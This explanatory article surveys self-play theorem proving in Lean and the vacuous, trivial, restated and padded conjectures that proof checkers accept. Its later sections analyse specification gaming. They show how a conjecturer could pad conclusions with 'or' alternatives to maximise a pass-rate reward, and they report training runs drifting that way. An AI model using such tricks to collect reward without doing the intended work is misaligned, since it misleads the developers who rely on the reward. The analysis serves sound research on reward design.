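# Vacuous, trivial and restated conjectures in self-play theorem proving

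## What does a proof checker verify when a model proposes its own theorems?

Self-play theorem proving trains language models to do formal mathematics. One model, the conjecturer, writes mathematical statements in a formal language. Another, the prover, tries to prove them, and a program called a proof checker tests each attempted proof. Both models learn from the results, and the cycle repeats. In some systems, a single model does both jobs.

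In self-play theorem proving, no human needs to read the proofs, because the checker accepts only correct ones. However, the checker does not test whether the conjecturer's statements have mathematical content. A statement with a correct proof can still contain almost no mathematics. Its hypotheses may contradict one another, it may follow in one step from a known lemma, it may be a known theorem under new names, or it may be a simple fact padded until it looks hard. All of these are called degenerate conjectures, and they can earn reward when the conjecturer's reward depends on the checker's verdicts.

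### Statements, proofs and tactics

A formal proof spells out an argument down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave the checking to software, as Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular program of this kind among mathematicians. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) contains about the smallest useful example of a Lean theorem. With a shorter name, it is:

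```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  exact h.symm
```

The first pair of brackets introduces two variables, the natural numbers a and b. The second holds a hypothesis, named h, that a equals b. The conclusion, b = a, comes after the brackets. Together, these mean that for any natural numbers a and b, if a equals b, then b equals a. Everything before `:=` is the statement, and the rest is the proof.

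The word `exact` is a tactic. *Tactics*, a chapter of the official textbook Theorem Proving in Lean 4, defines tactics as instructions for building a proof. `exact` fills the goal with the expression that follows it, here the hypothesis h with its two sides swapped. Some tactics are simple, such as `assumption`, which looks for a hypothesis that matches the goal, and others run long automated searches. Lean uses the tactics to build a proof term, which is a complete record of the argument, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks that term. A faulty tactic can therefore cause a confusing error message but not a wrong proof, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*.

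Most proofs build on existing results. Mathlib, the main library of formalised mathematics for Lean, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code, by Hales's count. Any proof can use them, so someone who needs the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, for example, can cite the library's version instead of proving it again.

### One round of self-play

A round of STP (Self-play Theorem Prover) is easy to follow because Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, print some of the system's input and output statements. A round begins with a seed statement, an existing theorem used as the starting point for a new one. In one example, the seed is the inequality 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for real x between 0 and 1. The conjecturer receives the seed, a proof of it and one lemma from that proof. It returns, without a proof, the new statement that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for the same x and every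 whole number n ≥ 1.

The prover then writes 32 separate proofs of the conjecture. Lean runs each of them, within limits of 200 seconds and 15 gigabytes of memory, and accepts or rejects it. The pass rate of a conjecture c is the share that Lean accepts:

pass rate(c) = accepted proofs of c ÷ sampled proofs of c

If Lean accepts 4 of the 32 attempted proofs, the pass rate is 0.125. In the same round, the prover makes at least half of its attempts on the unproved theorems in a fixed dataset, which the training is meant to help it prove.

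The prover then trains on accepted proofs, but only for statements with a pass rate below one half, since Dong and Ma count the others as trivial. The conjecturer trains on a filtered set of its own conjectures that the prover proved at least once, but rarely. This pushes the next batch of conjectures towards the edge of the prover's ability. In Lean, Dong and Ma repeated the cycle 48 times and generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs.

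*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a target theorem that the prover has not yet solved and prompts the conjecturer for a simpler, related one. It samples eight proofs per statement, and a third role scores the quality of each conjecture.

These systems rely heavily on the pass rate, which is a rough measure. It estimates the success rate, which *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) defines as the probability that a given prover produces a correct proof of a given theorem. This probability depends on both the prover and the theorem, so the same conjecture will have a different pass rate once the prover improves or is replaced.

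Small samples also make the estimate less accurate. If a prover has a 1% chance of proving a conjecture on each attempt, the chance that 32 attempts all fail is 0.99³², or about 72%. With eight attempts, it is 92%. A measured pass rate of zero therefore doesn't show whether a statement is false or just hard to prove. Dong and Ma examined 20 statements that their prover had failed to prove and judged 7 provable and 13 not.

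### Why researchers build such loops

The simpler alternative, expert iteration, is to sample proofs for a fixed set of theorems, keep those that the checker accepts, train on them and repeat. It works as long as the prover sometimes succeeds. A theorem on which every attempt fails yields no reward, so the prover learns nothing from it.

Dong and Ma measured how severe this becomes in an experiment with Isabelle, another proof assistant. When their prover had solved about 11% of the dataset, it wrote 2.5 million attempted proofs for the remaining 79,000 statements, and 131 were correct. Training on those 131 proofs had almost no effect. By contrast, the prover could prove at least 47% of the conjectures generated in self-play. In Lean, the full STP run eventually proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements translated from ordinary mathematical language. The best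 previous result with expert iteration was 13.2%.

Dong and Ma argue that formal mathematics is expensive to collect because it takes experts, and that a model is unlikely to learn college-level techniques from high-school problems alone. The shortage has eased since they wrote. Hales describes AI translation of informal mathematics into formal proofs as a practical reality in 2026, and mentions a group at Meta that translated a large part of 26 textbooks. But more theorems do not solve the problem of missing reward, because a prover gains no more from a new theorem than from an old one if it fails every attempt at both. Self-play offers a supply of statements that changes with the prover. Bailey and colleagues note that a self-play loop could in principle learn without limit, but that existing ones plateau in practice.

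The 47% figure shows why the loop is attractive, but it counts proofs without measuring what the conjectures say. A conjecturer that only restated that b equals a whenever a equals b would reach 100%. Including STP's proved conjectures in the final training stage raised results on two outside benchmarks by about 2 to 3%, which is better evidence that the conjectures had some value. That is an average over millions of statements, so many of them could still be worthless.

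### What acceptance guarantees

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that when Lean accepts a theorem, its kernel has accepted a proof that follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and the files it imports. Lean's logic has three standard axioms, and a user can list the axioms a theorem depends on to check that it uses no others. If a theorem has hypotheses, the proof shows that the conclusion holds whenever the hypotheses do. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* defines the verifier as a function that takes a theorem and a proof and returns 0 or 1, with no separate score for the theorem.

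The Reference separates what a statement means from whether it has a valid proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, illustrates the difference with a misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean compiles this statement without error, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

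In this case the checker still gives protection, since no proof of the false statement will compile. It gives no protection against a mistake that makes a statement weaker or vacuous, because that only makes the proof easier. If the botched version had required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, a proof of one or two lines would have compiled.

When people use Lean to confirm a known result, they read the formal statement to check that it matches that result, which takes work even for experts. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts around 38 in which the code does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper (OpenAI had not claimed that it did). For high-risk cases, the Lean Language Reference recommends comparator, a tool that confirms that a submitted proof proves exactly the statement a trusted person wrote. Self-play has no equivalent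 of the trusted person. The conjecturer writes the statement, and there is usually no informal theorem to compare it with.

Lean's acceptance of a proof therefore doesn't show that the theorem's hypotheses can ever hold, or that they are all needed. If the condition in the seed inequality above were "x is less than 0 and greater than 1", no real number would satisfy it. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of the inequality, of its opposite, or of 1 = 2 under that condition. The actual seed has an unnecessary condition, x ≤ 1. It needs only x ≥ 0, because (1 + x)² exceeds 1 + x² by exactly 2x. The conjecture that STP derived from the seed has the same unnecessary condition, and Lean's result is the same with or without it.

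Acceptance also doesn't show that a result is new. Proofs can cite Mathlib, so a copy of a Mathlib theorem has a valid one-line proof, which Lean accepts just as it would a long argument. Another of Dong and Ma's examples falls between a copy and a new result. The seed theorem was that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1 when n is at least 2, and the conjecture was that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. By the seed the remainder is 0 (Lean's conventions settle the cases x = 0 and x = 1), so the conjecture is weaker than the theorem it came from. Dong and Ma, who picked it by hand as one of three examples of quality, call it somewhat unusual and note that its bound is not tight, but suggest that it may help the model connect algebra with number theory. In a further example, the conjecturer produced a real generalisation by replacing a specific constant in the sum of a series with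 a variable, but an accepted proof of either conjecture counts as the same kind of success.

Lean also does not check whether a conjecture helps the prover, because that depends on the prover's current abilities and the target theorems, and the kernel receives neither. An elegant theorem that is irrelevant to every target might help less than a dull exercise that teaches a useful technique.

### Checker bugs and specification gaming

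A perfect proof checker would still accept degenerate conjectures, because their proofs are correct. This problem is separate from flaws that let wrong proofs through, which developers can repair. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel let through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) reports proofs that compiled while relying on an unproved placeholder. Lean now ships with four additional kernels, one of which has a proof of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

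The fault lies in what the training rewards. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation function and the developers or users did not intend it, whether or not the model meant to cheat.

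In self-play, the evaluation function is the conjecturer's reward, which typically combines the checker's verdicts with the prover's pass rate. The intended outcome is a supply of conjectures that make the prover better at its targets. A degenerate conjecture counts as specification gaming only if it also scores well, and some don't. For example, the prover would presumably succeed on all 32 attempts to prove that b equals a whenever a equals b, so STP's conjecturer would earn nothing for that statement. An equally empty statement could earn the full reward if it were written so that most proof attempts fail.

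Krakovna and colleagues blame such cases on the specification rather than the learning algorithm. They add that a strong algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. In self-play, a reward that works in a short run with a small model may therefore fail in a longer run or with a better conjecturer.

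## What makes a provable statement mathematically empty?

Most theorems have the form "if H, then C", where H is the hypotheses and C is the conclusion. A degenerate conjecture of this form can be vacuous (nothing satisfies H), a trivial instance of a known lemma, a restatement of a known theorem, or a padded version of a simple fact. Some statements have several of these faults.

### Vacuous statements

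Suppose that three positive numbers have a sum of 1 and a product of 1. Any equation at all then follows, as in this Lean-style sketch:

```
theorem vacuous (a b c : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (hsum : a + b + c = 1) (hprod : a * b * c = 1) :
    a ^ 5 + b = 2026 * c := by
  have h : a * b * c ≤ 1 / 27 := ...   -- explained below
  exfalso
  linarith
```

The average of three positive numbers is at least the cube root of their product. Here the average is 1/3, so the product is at most (1/3)³, or 1/27. The last hypothesis contradicts this by setting the product to 1. The tactic `exfalso` replaces the goal with False, which can be proved only from contradictory hypotheses, and `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, finds the contradiction. The proof doesn't depend on the original goal, a⁵ + b = 2026c, so it would also work for the negation of that equation.

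A contradiction proves everything because of how "or" works. If the hypotheses imply 1 ≤ 1/27, they also imply the weaker claim "1 ≤ 1/27 or a⁵ + b = 2026c". Arithmetic rules out the first half, so the second half must hold, and the same argument works for any other claim. Lean includes the basic rule that a proof of False yields a proof of any proposition. The rule never makes a true theorem false, since "if H, then C" applies only to cases where H holds, and here there are none.

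Models write statements with contradictory assumptions even when nothing rewards them for it. In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a language model to translate competition problems into Lean. One of the resulting statements had the hypotheses that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1, and that tan θ = 2√3. Its conclusion was that θ = 5π/3. Setting z = 1 in the first equation gives 1 = −1, a contradiction that proves the statement in one line. Without the assumption about z, the statement is false and could not be proved, because the tangent of 5π/3 is −√3.

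Other contradictions are harder to see. An olympiad problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, concerns an infinite word whose smallest period is N. An early Lean version assumed that N is a period and that no smaller natural number is. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period of every word. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) includes a model's proof that derives False from this contradiction without using any combinatorics. Considering only periods greater than 0 fixes the statement.

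*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a similar failure in a formal version of an entry on the zeros of Fresnel integrals, a pair of functions from optics. The hypotheses about the order of the zeros and the completeness of the list contradicted each other. A translation of the Lean code back into ordinary language was judged faithful, and only a review of the proof revealed the contradiction.

Vacuity can also come from assumed results. The Lean code for *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper, takes some theorems from the literature as hypotheses. If the formal version of any of these is false, the main theorems hold vacuously. According to the paper, vacuity is the most important failure that successful compilation cannot rule out.

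All these cases arose while people or models were formalising existing mathematics, so they are evidence about translation rather than self-play. They are still relevant to self-play because its target theorems often come from automatic translation. Bailey and colleagues asked a language model to remove unprovable statements from their target set. Their prompt counts a problem with contradictory premises as solvable because it is "vacuously true". This is logically correct, but it lets vacuous targets through the filter.

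### Trivial instances

One of the STP seeds described above was the theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1. Suppose that the library contains it under the name `sub_one_dvd`. Then this is a theorem too (the sign ∣ means "divides"):

```
theorem trivial_instance : 6 ∣ 7 ^ 50 - 1 := sub_one_dvd 7 50
```

The statement concerns a number with 43 digits, but its proof is only the lemma's name followed by the values of n and k. The lemma holds because nᵏ − 1 equals n − 1 times the sum 1 + n + n² + … + nᵏ⁻¹. A conjecturer given the lemma could write a new instance for every pair of values, but none would add a mathematical idea.

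Statements other than numerical substitutions can also be trivial. In *Beyond Correctness*, Porto (2026) tested 24 formal statements with six of Lean's automatic tactics, which together proved six of the statements. These included n ≤ n + 1 and "if n is even, then n + 0 is even". Another was a theorem about even numbers by a language model that had been told to state and prove something original. `aesop`, a general search tactic, proved that theorem without help. One case is weak evidence about models in general, but it illustrates that a statement with new wording may need no new argument.

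### Restatements

In the next pair, the second theorem is the first one rewritten (¬ means "not"):

```
theorem known (a b c : ℝ) (hab : a ≤ b) (hc : 0 ≤ c) :
    a * c ≤ b * c

theorem restated (x y z : ℝ) (hz : ¬ z < 0) (hxy : ¬ y < x) :
    ¬ y * z < x * z
```

A restatement might rename a theorem's variables, reorder its hypotheses and replace each "p ≤ q" with "not q < p". To prove the restatement, one converts its hypotheses back, applies the original theorem and converts the result. The original can be proved from the restatement in the same way. A trivial instance doesn't allow this, since the general divisibility lemma can't be recovered from the fact that 6 divides 7⁵⁰ − 1.

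Whether a rewriting is harmless depends on the objects the statement is about. For real numbers, "p ≤ q" and "not q < p" are equivalent because any two real numbers are comparable. The equivalence fails for sets ordered by inclusion, because two sets can each fail to contain the other. For example, "{2} is not strictly inside {1}" is true, but "{1} is inside {2}" is false. The same rewriting could therefore make a theorem about sets stronger, weaker or false.

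The narrowest definition of copying covers only renaming. *CompassPlay* (2026), a study that includes self-play in Lean, counts a conjecture as a pure renaming if it is identical to its seed after theorem names, bound variables and spacing are standardized. The study found many such copies during training, so this fault, unlike the vacuous translations above, has been directly observed in self-play. `restated` is not a pure renaming under this definition, because its hypotheses and inequality signs also differ. Bailey and colleagues use a slightly wider rule, instructing the conjecturer not to produce statements equivalent to the target "through renaming variables and premises".

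The simplest case is an exact copy of an existing theorem under a new name. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura et al., 2025) gives an example from basic topology, the theorem that an open set equals its own interior. When that theorem is already in the file, Lean's `exact?` command, which searches for an existing theorem that settles the goal, immediately proves a copy called `new_theorem`.

### Padded statements

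Padding leaves a simple fact in place and surrounds it with material that does no work:

```
theorem padded (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : y ^ 3 = 2) :
    0 ≤ x ^ 2 ∨ x * y = 17 ∨ y < x - 5 :=
  Or.inl (sq_nonneg x)
```

In Lean, the sign ∨ means "or", so proving one alternative proves the whole statement. The proof establishes the leftmost alternative by citing the lemma that a square is never negative. It uses neither hypothesis, and the other two alternatives are both false when x = 1.

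Each addition makes the theorem longer and logically weaker. An extra hypothesis restricts the cases to which the theorem applies, and an extra alternative gives the conclusion another way to be true. The padded version follows immediately from x² ≥ 0 but is not enough by itself to prove it. The additions can still make a proof harder to find, because a prover has to choose which alternative to prove and which hypotheses to ignore.

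Bailey and colleagues define redundant premises as those "not needed to prove the conclusion". Under their scoring instructions, a conclusion should ideally make one atomic claim, though a few closely related parts are allowed. A conclusion that joins several unrelated claims with "or" gets a quality score of zero. Because a language model applies these instructions, whether claims count as related is a matter of judgement, unlike whether a premise is needed.

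Padding can be as small as one unused variable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a competition problem whose Lean statement introduces a natural number n and never uses it. The seed inequality from STP had a redundant upper bound on x. Unneeded variables and hypotheses are common in ordinary mathematics too, and a deep theorem with one unneeded hypothesis is still deep. Padding makes a statement empty only when little remains without it.

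A special case joins a claim to its own negation. *Sage* (2026) examines what happens when a formaliser has to encode a yes-or-no question, such as whether some integer has a property P, without knowing the answer. One neutral encoding is "such an integer exists, or no such integer exists". *Sage* points out that a prover can close this in one step with the law of excluded middle, the rule that every proposition is either true or false. In the theorem about x², one alternative was provable by itself, but here the combined statement has a complete proof even if nobody can prove either one.

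### Lean's conventions and empty domains

Lean's functions return a value for every input of the right type, including inputs for which ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Division by zero gives 0, the square root of a negative real number is 0, and the logarithm of 0 is 0. These conventions spare users from proving at every step that an expression makes sense. They also create theorems about default values:

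```
theorem truncated (n : ℕ) (h : n < 5) : (n - 5) * (n ^ 3 + 7) = 0
theorem divided   (x : ℝ) : (x ^ 2 + 1) / (x - x) = 0
theorem never     (a b : ℕ) (h : a - b < 0) : a = b + 100
```

In `truncated`, n − 5 is 0 for every n below 5. Over the integers, the equation would be false for each of those n. `divided` is true for every x because its denominator is always zero. The hypothesis in `never` can't hold because no natural number is below zero, so the theorem is vacuous. A reader would probably take that hypothesis to mean that a is less than b.

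The same conventions can make a sensible theorem false. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of formalised algebra exercises, includes the claim that (1 + p) raised to the power pⁿ⁻² does not leave remainder 1 when divided by pⁿ, where p is an odd prime. The first Lean version allowed n = 1, for which Lean evaluates n − 2 as 0, so the exponent is p⁰ = 1. For p = 3, the claim is then that 4 does not leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, which is false. No proof of this version can compile, as with the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem above, whereas `truncated` is true and provable.

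Expressions that could trigger these conventions are common in fixed collections of problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran a program on 13 releases of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. It produced 1,518 warnings about possible division by zero and 796 about natural-number subtraction. A warning means only that the program could not prove the expression safe, and some problems appear in several releases, so these counts are not error rates.

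Empty domains work much like impossible hypotheses. In Lean, `Fin n` is the type of natural numbers smaller than n, so `Fin 0` has no members:

```
theorem empty_domain (f : Fin 0 → ℕ) : ∀ i, f i = 17 := fun i => i.elim0
```

The theorem is true for every i in `Fin 0` because `Fin 0` has no members, and "f i = 18" would have the same proof. Introducing a member of `Fin 0` amounts to assuming a natural number below zero. A general theorem about `Fin n` also covers the empty case n = 0, but it has content for every other n. Similarly, an unguarded division does little harm if only one value out of infinitely many makes the denominator zero.

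A faulty definition can also make a statement empty. Porto's translation system once defined "congruent number", a term from number theory for the area of a right triangle with rational sides, as True. The file compiled, and under that definition every number is congruent. A conjecturer that uses only Mathlib's definitions has fewer chances to make this mistake than one that writes its own.

### Contradictory hypotheses with real content

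Fermat's Last Theorem fits the description of a vacuous statement if one looks only at its hypotheses:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (hn : 3 ≤ n) (h : a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n) : False
```

Fermat's Last Theorem, which took more than 350 years to prove, is the claim that no natural numbers satisfy all five hypotheses. The more familiar version ends in aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ, but Lean defines "x ≠ y" as "x = y implies False", so the two versions are the same claim. The equation is a hypothesis in one and part of the conclusion in the other. Every nonexistence theorem has this form. The irrationality of √2, for instance, means that no positive whole numbers p and q satisfy p² = 2q².

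A rule that rejected all contradictory hypotheses would therefore reject some of the best theorems in mathematics. A vacuous statement is faulty because its conclusion has nothing to do with what the hypotheses imply. Replacing the conclusion of the first example with False gives the statement that no three positive numbers have both sum 1 and product 1, which is a reasonable exercise on inequalities. Replacing the conclusion of `fermat` with "a = b + 100" gives a provable statement that is roughly as hard as Fermat's Last Theorem but has an arbitrary conclusion. Difficulty alone therefore does not show that a conjecture has a meaningful conclusion. *Beyond LLM Judge* makes the idea of an irrelevant conclusion precise by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and testing whether the proof still compiles.

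Some theorems fall between these two cases because they draw a relevant conclusion from hypotheses that later turn out to be impossible. In 1909 Arthur Wieferich proved that if xᵖ + yᵖ = zᵖ for an odd prime p that divides none of x, y and z, then p² divides 2ᵖ⁻¹ − 1. This was an advance because very few primes pass that test. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s showed that nothing satisfies these hypotheses, so Wieferich's theorem now has a second proof that would work for any conclusion. Wieferich's original proof is still informative because it derives the conclusion from the equation rather than from a contradiction. Whether a theorem is empty in this sense therefore depends on how its hypotheses lead to the conclusion as well as on whether they can hold.

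### What depends on the library and on effort

Whether a statement is vacuous depends only on what its terms mean. Wieferich's hypotheses were already contradictory in 1909, although nobody could prove it. Adding lemmas to Mathlib or removing them will not produce three positive numbers with sum 1 and product 1. Better tools only change how soon someone notices the contradiction. Proving it may take one line, as with z = 1, or centuries of work.

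Whether a statement is trivial depends on which lemmas are already available. The fact that 6 divides 7⁵⁰ − 1 follows immediately from the lemma that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, but without that lemma it needs a calculation or a short argument. With a large library, even famous theorems can follow in one step. Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes use quite different ideas, but when Porto formalised them in Lean, both reduced to a call to the same Mathlib lemma.

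When a system adds its own results to its library, a statement that counts as novel in one round can stop being novel in the next. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) treats a conjecture as novel if `exact?` cannot prove it from Mathlib, the theorems generated so far and the conjectures that have already passed the check. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) uses `exact?` in a similar way and explicitly does not check whether a candidate has ever appeared in the history of mathematics.

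Whether a statement counts as trivial depends as much on the effort allowed as on the library. Porto concludes that triviality is a property of a formal statement, a tactic and a time limit taken together. In his example, `aesop` proved that the sum of four even numbers is even within the 30 seconds allowed. In earlier runs, with a more complicated formal version of the same theorem, the tactic exceeded its time limit by more than a factor of ten. Given enough time, a complete search would find a proof of any provable statement, so "trivial" needs a cut-off, which is partly arbitrary.

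Failure to find a quick proof is even weaker evidence that a conjecture is not empty. Onda and colleagues call a conjecture novel if `exact?` fails on it and potentially non-trivial if `aesop` fails. They note that a statement may be false if both tactics fail.

Restatement also depends on what is known, since there has to be an earlier theorem to restate. Padding depends on it only partly. Logic alone determines whether a conclusion follows without a certain hypothesis, but whether the remaining core is too simple to be interesting depends on the library and the reader.

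Statements that count as trivial or redundant by these definitions can still be useful. Special cases, for example, often help with a harder proof. In an example from Bailey and colleagues, their system took an unsolved target about the sides of a triangle and added an assumption about which sides are longer. The resulting conjecture is weaker than the target, but the target's proof has to split into cases by the order of the sides, and the conjecture handles one of them. When `aesop` can prove a conjecture, Onda and colleagues do not count it as non-trivial, but they still keep it as training material for a prover.

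A reformulation can be even more useful. The ProofNet benchmark originally described a perfect set, a notion from topology, as a closed set that equals its set of cluster points. A later version uses Mathlib's built-in predicate for perfect sets. Mathematicians treat the two descriptions as interchangeable on paper, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that a Lean user must first prove them equivalent, and that the built-in version then gives access to many more existing lemmas. A conjecturer that proposed this equivalence would be restating a definition, but a prover could use the result to prove theorems it previously couldn't.

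## Why do self-play rewards pay for empty statements?

Researchers want conjectures that make the prover better at its targets, but most self-play systems reward something easier to measure, the difficulty of a conjecture for the current prover. *CompassPlay* gives a common formula. A conjecture with pass rate s earns

reward = 1 − s, if s is above 0 and below 1

and nothing otherwise. A statement that the prover never proves may be false, and one that it always proves has little left to teach.

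Measuring the pass rate takes almost no extra compute, because the prover has to make the attempts anyway. A more direct method called SOAR trains a copy of the solver on each group of new tasks and bases the group's reward on how much the copy improves on reference problems. In *CompassPlay*'s coding experiments, 20 steps of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps with the difficulty reward took 71.

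Bailey and colleagues use the 1 − s formula with eight attempts, give zero to the easiest 30% of conjectures in each batch, and multiply the result by a quality score. Suppose that the prover finds one proof of a deep theorem in eight attempts, and one proof of a vacuous statement in another eight. The formula depends only on the pass rate, which is 1/8 for both, so before the quality score is applied, both receive 7/8, the highest reward available.

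The formula does penalise obviously trivial statements. Even if one attempt at "if a = b, then b = a" failed because of a syntax error, the reward would be only 1/8, or zero under the 30% rule. A vacuous statement with the hypotheses x < 0 and x > 1 would score no higher, because `linarith` finds the contradiction immediately.

An empty statement therefore has to look hard to get a high reward. The earlier example, with three positive numbers whose sum and product are both 1, could look hard because a prover may start with algebra on the conclusion, a⁵ + b = 2026c. That algebra leads nowhere, and an attempt will succeed only if it turns to the hypotheses. The reward is thus higher when the contradiction or trivial fact in a statement is harder to spot.

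### Expected reward over eight attempts

Training responds to average reward over many samples. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the expected reward with eight attempts is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The first term is the average of 1 − s. The second removes the cases where all eight attempts fail, since 1 − s would be 1 but the reward is 0. Ignoring the 30% rule, the expected reward peaks at about 0.65, when p is about 26%. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for self-play on software tasks. With a group of eight attempts, the expected reward has a single best solve rate strictly between 0 and 1, because eight attempts are too few to distinguish a tiny solve rate from zero.

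The tie at 7/8 therefore overstates the deep theorem's expected reward. If the prover has a 1% chance of proving it on each attempt, at least one of eight attempts succeeds only about 8% of the time, and the expected reward is 0.07. A disguised triviality with a 26% chance per attempt has an expected reward more than nine times as large.

Deep conjectures can also be false, whereas vacuous ones always have a proof because their hypotheses are contradictory. Suppose that 30% of a conjecturer's deep statements are true and that the prover has a 26% chance per attempt of proving each of those. The average reward is then 0.3 × 0.65, or about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for vacuous statements that are as hard to prove as the true ones. The 30% is invented for illustration, and a conjecturer that makes small changes to proved theorems would probably do better. The formula never gives an empty statement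 a higher reward than a meaningful one of equal difficulty. Self-play still favours empty statements because provable statements of a chosen difficulty are much easier to produce when they don't have to mean anything.

### Eight alternatives joined by "or"

A conjecturer can adjust a statement's difficulty simply by padding it. Suppose a conclusion has eight alternatives joined by "or". One is easy, such as x² ≥ 0, and the other seven are false or far beyond the prover. If the prover picks an alternative at random and succeeds only when it picks the easy one, each attempt has a 1 in 8 chance of success. Over eight attempts, the prover never succeeds 34% of the time, succeeds exactly once 39% of the time, and otherwise succeeds at least twice. The expected reward is 0.53, although x² ≥ 0 alone would earn nothing.

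| Alternatives | Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one proof in eight attempts | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 99.6% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 25% | 90% | 0.65 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 66% | 0.53 |
| 16 | 6.25% | 40% | 0.34 |

Against this prover, conclusions with four alternatives earn the highest reward. The best number of alternatives grows as the prover learns. If training teaches it to rule out three quarters of them immediately, a conclusion with four becomes trivial, while one with sixteen becomes as hard as four used to be and earns 0.65. The conjecturer can therefore keep its reward up by writing longer conclusions, without any new mathematics. A real prover doesn't choose at random, and it could defeat this particular strategy by learning a script that tries every alternative in turn. Still, the model fits what Bailey and colleagues saw in a long training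 run without the quality score, where most conclusions eventually contained "or".

Other measures of difficulty can also lead to padding. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, an earlier self-play system that starts from axioms alone. Minimo ranks proved conjectures by how unlikely their proofs are under the current model, labels the least likely 10% "hard", and trains the conjecturer to produce statements of a requested difficulty. In the last of five rounds on group theory, the conjecture with the longest proof, at nine steps, was that for every g in a group with identity element e, if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Multiplying by e changes nothing, so the conclusion reduces to e = (g⁻¹)², which is the hypothesis.

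Poesia and colleagues say that Minimo mostly finds harder conjectures by making statements longer and more complicated, because its library is fixed and it cannot save a lemma and build on it. Such conjectures did not prevent learning, at least over five rounds. Minimo's prover got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and a Lean tutorial game that it had never trained on.

### How STP selects conjectures

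STP has more safeguards than the 1 − s formula. Dong and Ma put the conjectures through a series of filters instead of giving each one a graded reward, and they train the conjecturer to write more conjectures like the ones that pass.

The conjecturer's first training data comes from existing proof libraries. Each example contains a lemma and two later theorems from the same file whose proofs both use it. The model receives the lemma, the first theorem and its proof, and learns to write the second theorem. In self-play, the seed takes the place of the first theorem, and the lemma comes from the seed's proof. Some lemmas, such as the fact that squares are never negative, appeared so often that Dong and Ma capped each at 10% of the prompts. For about half of the seed proofs, they also added a prompt with the proposition True as the lemma, which leaves the conjecturer free to write any kind of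 conjecture.

After the prover has made 32 attempts at each conjecture, the selection has five steps:

1. Keep conjectures with a pass rate above 0 and at most 1/4, which means one to eight accepted proofs.
2. Keep those with an accepted proof that uses the seed lemma.
3. Remove duplicates.
4. Divide the length of each conjecture's shortest accepted proof by the length of the conjecture, and drop the lowest 20%. Dong and Ma call this an elegancy filter and intend it to discourage artificially hard conjectures with complicated goals.
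5. Reweight the rest so that their topics resemble those of the unproved statements in the dataset.

Dong and Ma added the reweighting because early runs drifted towards algebraic manipulation, even when the seeds included number theory. The method compares statements by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers the model computes from each text. It gives more weight to conjectures whose embeddings are close to those of unproved statements.

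With these rules, the Lean run proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. Many of the remaining statements are false. Dong and Ma checked 20 unproved ones by hand and estimate that even a perfect prover could prove only 38.7% to 68.5% of the dataset. With 3,200 attempts per problem, the final model proved 65.0% of the test problems in miniF2F, a high-school-level benchmark, and 23.9% of those in ProofNet, a college-level one. In early 2025, these were the best results for models that write a whole proof at once.

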